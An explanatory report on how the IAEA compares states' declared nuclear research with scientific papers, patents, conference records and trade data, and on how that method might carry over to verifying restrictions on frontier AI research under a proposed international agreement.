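# Checking Declared Research Against Publications, Patents and Collaborations in Nuclear and AI Verification

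## What states must declare about nuclear research, and what an AI declaration might contain

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. Most of this checking begins with a declaration, a formal statement of the material, facilities and activities that a state must report under an agreement. Since the late 1990s, many states have also had to declare some of their nuclear research. Research is hard to inspect because a promising design may exist only on a few people's computers. But scientists tend to publish, apply for patents and work with colleagues abroad, so IAEA analysts compare what a state declares with what its scientists have made public.

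People who study AI governance have begun to ask whether the same comparison could support a future agreement restricting AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects the IAEA's practice of analysing scientific literature to transfer easily to public AI research. This claim covers only people who break the rules and still publish.

A declaration is correct if its statements are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the state had to report. To check correctness, an inspector reads an entry and looks for evidence about what it describes. Checking completeness is harder because an omitted activity has no entry, so someone must first find the activity elsewhere and then notice that it is missing from the declaration.

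Until 1991 the IAEA worked mainly on correctness. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities whether they have reported it or not. In practice inspectors mostly verified declared material at declared facilities. Iraq had accepted such an agreement in 1972. Baute, in *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue*, an account from inside the IAEA, describes what came to light in 1991: for about a decade Iraq had run undeclared work, from research and development through to the production of nuclear material, in parallel with the activities that inspectors were checking. Accurate accounts of the declared material could not have exposed it. (Whether Iraqi scientists' publications could have done so is a question that researchers took up later.)

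The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, a reform meant to let it verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fell within its existing legal powers, but others needed a new legal instrument. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states adopt individually on top of their safeguards agreements. The protocol mattered for research because the standard safeguards agreement doesn't mention research or technology, as Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Supporting the Additional Protocol declarations on nuclear research and technology*. A laboratory could spend years working on a centrifuge, the fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium, and the state would have little to report under that agreement as long as no uranium went into the machine.

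The IAEA wanted to close that gap. Its *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), its advice to states on filling in the forms, gives two examples of equipment that engineers can develop to an advanced level without nuclear material: centrifuges, and the columns and contactors that separate plutonium from spent fuel.

### Which research a state has to declare

Three provisions of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) deal with research. They differ in whose work they cover and in how hard the state must try to report it.

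| Article | Research covered | Subjects | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Work without nuclear material, anywhere in the world, that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf | All the fuel cycle areas in Article 18 | The state must declare it |
| 2.b.(i) | Work without nuclear material inside the state that has no such link to the state | Enrichment, reprocessing, and the processing of certain highly radioactive waste | The state must make "every reasonable effort" |
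| 2.a.(x) | Research planned for the next ten years | Development of the nuclear fuel cycle | The state must declare plans once its authorities have approved them |

Article 2.a.(i) requires only a loose link to the state. The IAEA counts ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing as state involvement. Its sample declaration, for the fictional country of Ruritania, lists a privately funded laser enrichment study because a government laboratory carries it out. It also lists a waste study, still at the literature review stage, in a neighbouring country.

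Article 2.b.(i) covers private work, but only on the subjects closest to weapons material: enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235; reprocessing, which extracts plutonium and uranium from used fuel; and the treatment of waste that still contains plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium. A company that designs a fuel-pellet furnace with its own money and no state involvement falls under neither article. If an analyst finds the company's patent but no matching entry in the declaration, the mismatch is not a breach.

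Article 18 defines fuel cycle research as work specifically related to developing a process or system for conversion of nuclear material, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (assemblies for experiments with chain reactions), reprocessing, or processing of the waste described above. The definition excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, as well as research on medical, agricultural and industrial uses of radioisotopes, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance.

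The exclusion of basic research causes the most difficulty, and the IAEA offers states a two-part test for applying it. A state should report research if success would lead to a direct application, and if that application is at least partly related to developing one of the seven processes. Measuring chemical reaction rates to design a reprocessing method is reportable, but similar chemistry aimed at recovering a medical isotope is not, because it doesn't meet the second condition. Simulations, feasibility studies and safety research count if they address one of the seven areas. A device for checking a reactor's pipes for wear does not count, because it falls under maintenance.

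The test depends on the purpose of the research, which is hard to judge from a paper. Two groups can publish nearly identical measurements when only one of them is working towards a reprocessing plant, and a paper's introduction is a poor guide to which. The guidelines are also only advice; the Protocol is the binding text. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) reserves the term "undeclared activities" for activities that a state was obliged to declare and did not, so an analyst cannot yet apply it to the work in a borderline paper. Covert research is a still narrower category, because it also requires an intent to hide the work.

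These requirements bind only states that have brought a protocol into force, and the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of its measures to accept. The UK, for example, agreed to declare fuel cycle research only where it is done for, done with or otherwise relevant to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The United States and China, which would matter most in any AI agreement, are also nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so the precedent for declaring research in full comes from other countries.

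### What an entry looks like

A state sends its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and updates it by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year. Each research entry gives the fuel cycle stage, the organisation, an address precise enough for an inspector to find the site, and a general description of the work. Under the IAEA's guidelines, that description consists of a title and project number, the state's connection to the work, what the researchers are doing, how far they have got, what the results are for, and any collaborating organisation abroad. The guidelines' list does not include the researchers' names.

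Here is a constructed entry on that pattern, for an invented state:

| Field | Constructed entry, Estmark, Article 2.a.(i), calendar year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fuel cycle stage | Enrichment of nuclear material |
| Location | Institute of Applied Mechanics, Building 6, 14 Harbour Road, Velin, Estmark |
| General description | Rotor vibration study, project IAM-25-03, funded by the Ministry of Energy. Bench tests of a single centrifuge rotor without nuclear material. Objective: to measure vibration at operating speed. In progress, completion due December 2026. No foreign collaborator. |

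Suppose that in 2026 a journal prints an article on rotor vibration. Its authors give the Velin institute as their address and thank the Ministry of Energy for its support. This confirms the declared organisation, place, subject and funding source. If one author works at a university in another country, the statement about collaborators may be incorrect. If the methods section describes a test stand in a different city, the declaration may be incomplete, because the IAEA asks for a separate entry for each location. An article reporting tests with uranium gas would matter more, since it would contradict the claim that the project uses no nuclear material and bring the work under the safeguards agreement itself.

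Much of the entry, however, can't be checked against a paper. The Protocol requires only a general description, at the level of a project or programme, and the more general the wording, the less likely a publication is to contradict it. If Estmark had written "research on rotating machinery for enrichment", almost any article from the institute would have been consistent with the declaration.

The timetable also creates innocent mismatches. A state need not declare work that begins in January 2025 to the IAEA until 15 May 2026, and researchers can easily present it at a conference before then. If an old project is missing from the latest update, that also means little, because the IAEA treats an earlier entry as valid until the state changes it. Article 2.a.(x) helps a little, because the state should have declared the project under that article before work began if the authorities had approved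 it as part of a long-term plan.

### What the IAEA compares a declaration with

The IAEA sorts its information about a state into three streams. The first comes from the state and consists of declarations, accounting reports, and answers to follow-up questions. The second comes from the IAEA's own safeguards work, such as inspections and the evaluation of material balances. The third is all other relevant information, including open source information (scientific papers, patents, trade records, satellite images and news reports that anyone can lawfully obtain) and third party information, such as a government's report that it refused an export licence. In a continuing review called the state evaluation, a group of IAEA staff assigned to each state checks whether the three streams are consistent with one another and with the state's obligations.

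The IAEA notes that the great majority of the information it uses comes from the state itself and from the agency's safeguards work, so open sources make up a small share. For research without nuclear material, open sources probably provide the larger share, because there is no material to measure and inspectors seldom have grounds to visit. Under Article 4 of the Protocol, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify declarations, and it can visit a research location away from a nuclear site only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, which often has to be found through desk research.

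One check on a state's declaration can come from other states' declarations. Idinger, Rialhe and colleagues, all IAEA staff, reported in *Extraction and Analysis of Information Related to Research & Development* (2014) that most states declare research under the three articles and that the IAEA had begun to link related entries across states. If Estmark lists a joint project with a neighbour and the neighbour's declaration has no matching entry, one of the two declarations may have a gap. They also described difficulties in linking international projects this way. The check cannot detect a project that both states leave out.

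Publications can fill part of that gap, and they also reveal things that no state had to report. Sevini and colleagues point to transfers of know-how to other countries, which export control rules cover but the Protocol's declarations do not. A paper with authors in two countries may be a sign of such a transfer. The guidelines recommend that states name foreign partners on a declared project, but this is not binding and does not cover what the partners shared.

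### A declaration for AI research

No treaty requires states to declare AI research. The most concrete proposal is a draft by members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on risks from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

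Article VIII of their draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or make the agreement harder to verify. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. A division of the coalition's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but each state must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Prohibited research must stop, and states may not fund, host, teach or publish it.

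Only controlled AI research resembles the nuclear case. Enrichment research is lawful if a state declares it, so analysts look for undeclared work, and they would do the same for controlled AI research. Nobody would declare prohibited research, so a paper showing that someone had done it after the ban would be evidence of a violation without being compared with a declaration. The division could also move the line between the classes as circumstances change, so an analyst would need to know which rules were in force both when researchers did the work and when they published it.

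Neither Article VIII nor Article IX, which covers verification of the research rules, sets out a form for declaring controlled research. Article IX relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors inside selected organisations. Scher's proposal in the 2026 paper is closer to the nuclear model. Organisations with a significant risk of doing banned research would probably have to declare themselves to the verifying authorities, and they might register their research plans in advance, much as states report ten-year plans under Article 2.a.(x). Companies as well as states could then make declarations. Scher also considers having the authorities review controlled research before publication, which would give them more information but might leave outsiders with fewer papers to read.

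To test the method on AI at all, one has to assume a form of entry. The assumption from here on is a modest one: an entry names the organisation, the place, the general subject and the responsible staff. A constructed example, in which the authorities have classed the work as controlled, might read:

| Field | Constructed AI entry |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Norvale Laboratory, a private company |
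| Place | 3 Mill Street, Velin, Estmark |
| General subject | Methods that reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose language models |
| Responsible staff | R. Sandor (head of group), T. Imre |

Location is a less reliable field in an AI declaration than in a nuclear one. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Under the nuclear guidelines, each location of a project gets its own entry. The same rule would give this project three entries, though a paper by the employee might show only the company's address.

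The staff field has no counterpart in the nuclear guidelines. It makes sense for AI because the relevant people are few and many of them are named on their published work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names in the public contributor lists for six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. The rest of the estimate is an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which had not published enough about their contributors for a count.

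## Collecting papers, patents, conference records and trade data

An analyst checking Estmark's entry on rotor vibration first has to find documents about the project, and these become public at very different times. The table below follows the hypothetical project from its approval to its last publication. The delays are typical, though any of them could easily be a few months shorter or longer.

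| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Ministry of Energy adds the project to its public grant database |
| February 2025 | The institute advertises a tender for a machine that balances rotors |
| July 2025 | The imported machine enters Estmark's customs statistics |
| August 2025 | The institute files a patent application, which the patent office keeps confidential |
| September 2025 | An engineer presents early results at a conference |
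| 15 May 2026 | Estmark's declaration for 2025 falls due |
| October 2026 | A journal publishes an article on the tests |
| February 2027 | The patent office publishes the application |
| 2028 | A doctoral student deposits a thesis |

Before the declaration is due, the analyst could find a project title, a tender, a customs figure and a conference abstract. The article, patent and thesis describe the work much more fully, but they come out so late that they are better for checking past declarations than for noticing a new project.

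*Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) lists the parts of an Additional Protocol declaration whose evaluation largely depends on open sources. The list includes research that does not involve nuclear material, the manufacture and trade of specified equipment, holdings of uranium and thorium as source material, and plans for future nuclear infrastructure.

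### Papers, reports and project databases

The obvious starting point is the International Nuclear Information System (INIS), a free database that the IAEA founded in 1970. It held nearly 5 million reports, books, articles and conference papers by March 2025, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA digital library adds information platform* (2025). 134 IAEA member states contribute material, and the IAEA adds records from large publishers such as Elsevier and Springer (Bales, 2025). According to IAEA figures for 2023, it was growing by 100,000 records a year and held 634,000 full texts, about one for every eight items. For most other items, INIS provides only a description, and an analyst has to get the document elsewhere.

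INIS has good coverage of laboratory reports and other material that commercial databases omit. But a government that has left a project out of its declaration can also leave the project's reports out of what it sends to INIS. The publishers' records don't have this problem, because they reach the IAEA without going through the state.

Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science cover all the sciences, which matters because an article on rotor vibration may appear in a mechanical engineering journal that nobody thinks of as nuclear. Both databases record authors, their institutions, citations and often funders in a fairly regular form, so software can process them. Both include only selected journals, and they cover English-language journals better than regional ones. Access requires a subscription. The main delay comes before a paper reaches either database, because finishing the work,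 writing it up and getting through peer review can together take well over a year.

Conference records appear sooner but contain less. A typical example is the online record of *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014), a poster from the IAEA's 2014 safeguards symposium. It lists the day and hour of the presentation, the six authors, their employer, the software they used and their four data sources: INIS, Web of Science, Elsevier's ScienceDirect and the European Patent Office. It mentions several case studies but doesn't give their results. A similar record from a foreign laboratory would still be useful to an analyst, because it would establish who was working on what, where and when. Full proceedings may follow months later or not at all, and organisers often let conference websites lapse, so someone has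 to save the page while it is still online.

Institute reports often describe work that never becomes a paper. A laboratory's annual report may list its projects, new equipment and visiting scientists. It usually appears in the national language, some months after the year ends. Baute notes that annual reports from nuclear facilities and regulators can help inspectors assess whether declarations are correct and prepare for field visits. The reports are free to read, but the institute chooses what to include and can take them down.

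Theses appear even later, typically three to five years after the research starts, but they describe the apparatus at greater length than a journal would allow, and they name the supervisor and the laboratory. Most are free, though they are scattered across university repositories, and a university can delay the release of a sensitive one.

Public project databases, by contrast, often list research around the time it begins. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of EU-funded research, gives each project's aims, dates, budget and participating organisations. Anyone can download the data for free. Because CORDIS names all the partners in a project, it is a good check on whether a declaration has omitted a foreign collaborator. However, it leaves out research funded only by national governments, armed forces or companies. The EU's nuclear research money goes mainly to fusion, safety, waste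 and radiation protection, so an undeclared enrichment project is unlikely to have an EU grant. Many countries publish databases of their own grants, which vary greatly in detail.

### Patents and the 18-month wait

A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. It also gives the filing date and names the inventors and the applicant, often their employer. In much of the world, an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent because the invention is no longer new, though the United States allows a year's grace. Inventors therefore tend to file before they publish, and El Gebaly and colleagues conclude that patents can be an early indicator of relevant activities.

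An analyst can't see a patent application when the inventor files it. Patent offices generally keep an application confidential for 18 months from the first filing and then publish it, whether or not they have granted the patent. In the constructed case, the institute files in August 2025, a month before its engineer speaks at the conference. The application becomes public in February 2027, four months after the journal article.

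A patent application is also published after the declaration for the year of filing is due, unless the applicant asks for early publication, which many offices allow. States declare their 2025 research by 15 May 2026, but an application filed on the first day of 2025 would normally appear in July 2026.

Patents still give early warning. A company may never publish a paper on its work, which makes its patent the first public document about it. A new enrichment method can also take a decade or more to get from the laboratory to a plant, so an analyst who learns of it after 18 months still learns of it early. The filing date also shows that the work existed by then, which helps the analyst decide which year's declaration should have included it.

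Some patent applications are never published. An applicant can prevent publication by withdrawing in time, and in the United States an applicant who doesn't intend to file abroad can ask the patent office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the office can also order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. The UK has similar powers. Enrichment and reprocessing are natural subjects for such orders, so patent searches are probably least reliable for the research that matters most to the IAEA.

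A state can withhold an invention's details from the public while declaring the project to the IAEA in general terms, so a secrecy order is not evidence of a false declaration.

The European Patent Office offers a free worldwide patent search service and sells bulk data for large-scale analysis. Ownership is harder to establish, because a company can file through a subsidiary, or inventors can file in their own names, and the document may then not mention the laboratory where they did the work.

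### What purchases can reveal

A laboratory that publishes nothing still has to buy equipment, and the Additional Protocol covers part of this trade. Under Article 2.a.(ix), states report their exports of items listed in Annex II, which include heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite and equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as centrifuge rotors. Each report gives the item, quantity, date and intended place of use in the receiving country. States send these reports within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so they arrive much sooner than the annual update on research.

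The importing state does not have to report the same shipment unless the IAEA asks, and it then has 60 days to confirm what the exporter reported. Suppose a supplier country reports sending rotor tubes to 14 Harbour Road in Velin, but Estmark has declared no centrifuge research. The mismatch would rest on another government's formal statement, which is far better evidence than a conference abstract. The IAEA could ask Estmark to confirm the import before asking what the tubes were for.

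The arrangement has large gaps. It binds only exporting states with a protocol in force, and 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). It doesn't cover purchases from a domestic supplier or most dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. A general-purpose balancing machine, vacuum pumps and carbon fibre would be useful on a centrifuge test stand, and an exporter could send them to Estmark without reporting them under Article 2.a.(ix).

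*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a voluntary reporting scheme through which states can send the IAEA extra trade data monthly or quarterly, including shipping routes and transactions below the thresholds for compulsory reporting. A state is unlikely to volunteer data on a shipment it wants to hide, but its supplier might report the shipment.

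For dual-use goods, analysts can also use customs statistics. Customs authorities classify goods with the Harmonized System, a set of product codes whose first six digits are the same worldwide. The United Nations publishes the resulting trade figures in its Comtrade database. *A Visual Atlas on Strategic Trade* (Versino, Cagno and colleagues, 2018) uses these data to chart the trade in goods such as graphite, carbon fibre, aluminium tubes, vacuum pumps and machine tools. It uses a version that reconciles importers' and exporters' figures, which often give different values for the same trade.

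Versino and colleagues acknowledge that the codes also cover many goods of no strategic value. The code for balancing machines includes the wheel balancers found in garages. The public figures are national totals that do not name the buyer, so Velin's one machine would not stand out among Estmark's other imports. Customs statistics are better for spotting an unusual change, such as a country with little heavy industry suddenly importing a lot of carbon fibre.

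An analyst can connect a purchase with a laboratory only if a record names the buyer. Commercial firms sell such shipping records for some countries. Public institutes often have to advertise large purchases, and the tenders can be informative because suppliers need to know what a machine has to do before they can quote a price. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which sets out where the safeguards department wants outside help, reports that the department had identified and evaluated several new sources of trade and procurement data and needed support to continue.

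Even if Estmark had declared nothing and the institute had published nothing, an analyst could still find the February 2025 tender online. It is for a machine that can balance long, thin rotors at very high speed, which would suit a centrifuge or some flywheels that store energy. The tender can't show which use is intended, but it gives the analyst a place, a date and a reason to ask what the machine is for. If the institute had also bought a machine for winding carbon fibre into tubes and an electrical supply for high-speed motors, there would be fewer innocent explanations, though a flywheel would still be one of them.

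The IAEA built up its expertise in this field almost by accident. According to Baute, an IAEA team had been reviewing all the contracts under the Oil for Food programme, which allowed Iraq to sell oil and buy civilian goods while it was under sanctions. In December 2003, Libya's nuclear programme came to light, along with a black market in nuclear technology. The safeguards department took over the Iraq team, whose members already knew how to read purchase records.

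*Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (2021), by Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues at the IAEA, describes the two main ways the agency now uses trade analysis. Analysts compare a state's declarations with trade records, evidence of what its industry can make, and the technical assistance it has received, to help check whether the declarations are complete. They also use this information to estimate how long the state would need to complete each step towards plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon. *Assessing States' Industrial Capabilities in Support of Safeguards State Evaluation* (2021) dates the IAEA's work on industrial capabilities to the early 2000s.

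These time estimates affect inspections even when no purchase looks suspicious. The IAEA sorts possible routes to weapons material into those a state could complete within two years, in two to five, or in five or more, and puts more verification effort into the shorter ones. If trade data show that a state has acquired the industry to make its own centrifuge parts, the IAEA may move a route into a shorter class and visit the state more often, even if no one suspects it of an omission.

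### How the IAEA collects and sorts documents

Since the mid-1990s the IAEA has kept its open source material in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS). At first, staff searched the internet by hand, printed pages as PDF files and ran scripts to upload them (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, 2018, *OSIS 2.0*). The IAEA later added automatic collection based on keywords, and in early 2018 it introduced a rebuilt system that took over collecting and formatting files. Skoeld and colleagues thought it essential that analysts stay involved in deciding whether an item is relevant, how to categorise it and who should receive it.

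Krawec, who would like to see researchers build a public equivalent for AI, gives a detailed account of how the system works now:

1. Software searches the web for keywords about the fuel cycle and its technologies and materials. It collects news, government publications, company announcements, social media posts, analytical reports and journal articles, and it can also take in photographs, video and audio.
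2. New items enter the system twice a day.
3. The software tags each item with the country, the facility, the author or publisher and the stage of the fuel cycle, and it predicts how relevant the item is to safeguards.
4. An analyst confirms or discards the item and corrects any wrong tags.
5. Analysts use the confirmed items in the yearly review of each state's nuclear programme.

Each analyst covers a portfolio of countries. Krawec estimates, without citing a document, that an analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this sorting. If that is right, an analyst who spent the full hour on sixty items would have one minute for each. A minute is enough to discard an irrelevant news story but not to work out whether an article on rotor vibration concerns a centrifuge.

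*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes a separate search for scientific papers, in which analysts write their own queries and compare the publications they find with a state's declared activities. The report points out that such a search finds only documents containing the chosen terms, however experienced the analyst. The automatic collection in OSIS has the same weakness. Its keywords could miss an article that mentions "rotor" and "vibration" but never uranium, or the system could collect the article but give it a low relevance score.

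The amount of material that passes through the system today is hard to estimate. In 2009 Barletta and colleagues reported that the IAEA was compiling more than 100 "state files" a year, each a collection of political, economic, scientific and technical information about one country. Software was filtering thousands of items a day, and analysts were reviewing hundreds. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the IAEA's 2025 totals of nearly 3,000 in-field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images, but gives no total for documents. The IAEA's report for the year to June 2025 describes better tools for increasing the number of automatically collected items that analysts judge relevant, but it doesn't give a count either.

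These accounts also do not establish recall, the share of relevant items that the system catches. Recall is the most useful measure for a completeness check because a missed relevant item may leave an undeclared project unnoticed, while an analyst can discard an irrelevant item in seconds.

### Language models in the IAEA's work

The IAEA used machine learning on open sources before it introduced a chatbot. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges*, describe models that assess documents' relevance and classify them. Parada and colleagues mention an IAEA prototype that assigned documents to parts of the fuel cycle. Those working on the prototype were also interested in software that measures how similar two documents are, which could identify new research or match work that two collaborating states had described differently.

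Large language models, which generate text and can answer questions about documents, came later. In its 2025 report, the IAEA announced a chatbot for its safeguards department that uses an offline model on the agency's own premises. The stated benefit is streamlined administrative support, so the announcement is not evidence that the IAEA uses the chatbot to judge research papers. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) sets up an initiative called SGAi to identify uses for AI across safeguards and put them into practice.

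Parada and colleagues suggest one such use, in which software would search the IAEA's own library for passages relevant to an analyst's question and a language model would answer from them. Staff could update the system by changing the library, without retraining the model, and an analyst could check the passages behind an answer. They warn that models sometimes invent answers and that people can use models to plant false information in open sources. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but both problems are still reasons for an analyst to read the original source before asking a state about it.

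Language models may be most useful for reading what analysts have no time to read. A model could read the methods section of every article from Velin and note each test stand, funder and foreign partner. To compare the results with Estmark's declaration, however, it would need access to confidential information. The IAEA cannot simply send that information to a company's servers, so it could not use many of the strongest models unless their developers let it run them on its own machines.

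### Foreign languages and paid databases

Much of the material an analyst needs is not in English. In 2009 Barletta and colleagues wrote that in-depth research into the technical literature often relied on non-English sources. They said that staff shortages limited how many articles the IAEA could translate and that it was evaluating machine translation. Translation software has since become far better, but confidentiality still limits its use. The IAEA's priorities for 2026 include efficient processing of multilingual information on its air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. An analyst could paste a public article into an online translator, but a query about a particular laboratory might reveal what the IAEA is interested in.

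Member states fill some of the gap. The IAEA's 2022–2023 programme lists regional collection centres for East Asia and the Middle East under the UK's support programme, a South Korean project to supply open source information, and South African help with new media. These arrangements give the IAEA language skills it could not easily hire. But people supported by one member state may influence what the IAEA reads about another, so it makes sense to check their selections against material IAEA staff have collected themselves.

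The IAEA's database subscriptions also depend on outside support. Barletta and colleagues noted that common search engines reached only a small fraction of the available information, and that the IAEA therefore used several subscription databases, mainly for scientific and technical literature. In its 2022–2023 programme, the IAEA asked donors for access to paid databases and called this support essential. It put the unfunded part of the safeguards department's work at €69.1 million for the two years, up from €45.7 million in 2018–2019. In January 2026 it was still describing its budgets as strained. The regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements to the IAEA's capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions, so the amount of scientific literature analysts can search may depend on what donors choose to fund.

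## Turning documents into a list of organisations and projects

An analyst who has collected a few thousand documents about Estmark can't yet compare them with its declaration. The declaration lists projects, and the documents follow no such order. The institute in Velin may appear under half a dozen spellings, three articles may describe the same test stand, and most of the pile will have nothing to do with the fuel cycle. The analyst has to turn the pile into a list with the same fields as the declaration, and the work goes roughly like this:

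1. Take search terms from a technical description of each fuel cycle process.
2. Combine the terms into a query and run it on the databases.
3. Remove irrelevant results.
4. Match the different names of the same organisation or person.
5. Extract the authors, affiliations, materials and partners from each document.
6. Map the links among them.
7. Have a specialist read the papers that still look important.

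Analysts go back and forth between these steps because the papers the specialist reads at the end often contain terms missing from the query.

### Where the search terms come from

A search for "uranium" and "centrifuge" finds papers that state their subject plainly. To find others, an analyst has to know what else centrifuge development involves, such as bearings, motors and strong, light tubes. The IAEA keeps this knowledge in the Physical Model, a reference work on every process that can produce material for a nuclear weapon. Besides the main processes in Article 18, it covers uranium mining, heavy water and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. *The IAEA's Physical Model* (Boyer, Disser and colleagues, *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, 2018) explains how the agency uses it.

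The model has ten sections on each process, including specially designed equipment, dual-use equipment, materials, research and training, and by-products. The IAEA rates each indicator as weak, medium or strong, depending on how specifically it points to that process. Here is how an analyst might turn some of the sections into search terms for gas centrifuges. The terms and ratings are illustrative, not the IAEA's own.

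| Type of indicator | Possible search terms | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed equipment | rotor bellows, gas scoop | Strong |
| Research and training | separation cascade, separative power | Strong |
| Nuclear material | uranium hexafluoride (the gas that goes into the machine) | Medium |
| Dual-use equipment | frequency converter, filament winding, rotor balancing | Weak or medium |
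| Non-nuclear material | carbon fibre, maraging steel (a very strong alloy) | Weak |

A strong term returns few documents, and most of them are worth reading. A weak term such as "carbon fibre" also returns papers on aircraft and bicycles, so it is useful only when combined with others. But the Velin article on rotor vibration might contain only weak terms.

The terms also go out of date. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the existing volumes did not sufficiently cover laser enrichment, small modular reactors or pyroprocessing, a way of reprocessing fuel at high temperature, and that the IAEA was revising them. Sevini and colleagues point out that the Additional Protocol's list of reportable exports still follows the 1995 version of a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. The group has amended its list many times since, so an analyst who took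 search terms only from the Protocol would be looking for the technology of the early 1990s.

### What a wider query gains and costs

Most databases accept Boolean queries, which combine terms with AND, OR and NOT. The query *"gas centrifuge" AND (uranium OR enrichment)* returns documents that contain the phrase and at least one of the two other words. NOT removes unwanted subjects but can easily remove relevant documents too. An analyst might add *NOT flywheel* to exclude papers on energy storage and lose a centrifuge paper whose introduction mentions that flywheels have similar rotors.

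Stewart, Lee and ElGebaly (2018), in *Automated Processing of Open Source Information for Nonproliferation Purposes*, describe search tools that go beyond Boolean queries. A synonym search for "frequency changer" also looks for "frequency converter". A proximity search requires two words to appear close together, and a fuzzy search allows for scanning errors in old documents. They also describe the choice every analyst has to make between searching narrowly, which may miss something important, and collecting everything, which takes time to sort.

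Two measures make this choice easier to discuss:

- Precision = relevant documents returned ÷ all documents returned
- Recall = relevant documents returned ÷ all relevant documents that exist in the database

In a hypothetical case, specialists have read every engineering paper that Estmark's scientists published over ten years and found 50 about developing centrifuges. An analyst who doesn't know what they found tries one query and then widens it twice.

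| Query | Returned | Relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gas centrifuge" AND uranium | 25 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| As above, OR "isotope separation" OR "separation cascade" | 80 | 36 | 45% | 72% |
| As above, OR (rotor AND (vibration OR balancing OR "carbon fibre")) | 600 | 48 | 8% | 96% |

Adding the two phrases about separation takes little extra work. The analyst reads 55 more documents and finds 16 relevant ones, or about one in three. Adding the rotor terms brings 520 more documents, of which 12 are relevant, or one in 43. But the Velin article, which never mentions uranium, turns up only among those 520. An undeclared project is also more likely to turn up there, because its researchers have reason to avoid the obvious words.

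In real work nobody has read everything, so the analyst can calculate precision but has to estimate recall. One way is to run two different searches and compare their results. Suppose the middle query finds 36 relevant papers, and following the references in known centrifuge papers finds 30, including 24 that the query also found. If the two searches are independent, the total should be about 36 × 30 ÷ 24 = 45. The true number in this example is 50. The estimate is too low because both searches tend to miss the same papers, those that use unusual words and cite nobody in the field, and these are the papers that matter most. The analyst would believe that recall was 80% when it was 72%.

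For a declaration check, recall is better measured over organisations and projects than over documents, because the final list contains organisations and projects. Missing nine of an institute's ten papers on a project does little harm, but missing a company's only paper leaves the company off the list.

### What the European Commission's queries found

The most detailed public example of such queries comes from TIM Dual-Use, a web platform that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed with the University of Liège. It searches Scopus abstracts, patents from more than 90 authorities and EU-funded projects, going back to 1996. Papers can be in any language if their titles and abstracts are in English. Sevini and colleagues used the platform to search for several of the manufacturing activities listed in Annex I of the Additional Protocol, reasoning that each of them draws on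 research.

| Query | Documents | Countries | Most active country | Types of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuges | 485 | 21 | Russia (84 documents) | 38% articles, 34% patents, 28% conference papers |
| Laser separation of isotopes | 68 | 18 | Not given | Mostly articles |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | 273 | 32 | United States (86) | Nearly 80% articles and conference papers |
| Reactor control rods | 1,980 | 51 | China (628) | More than half patents |

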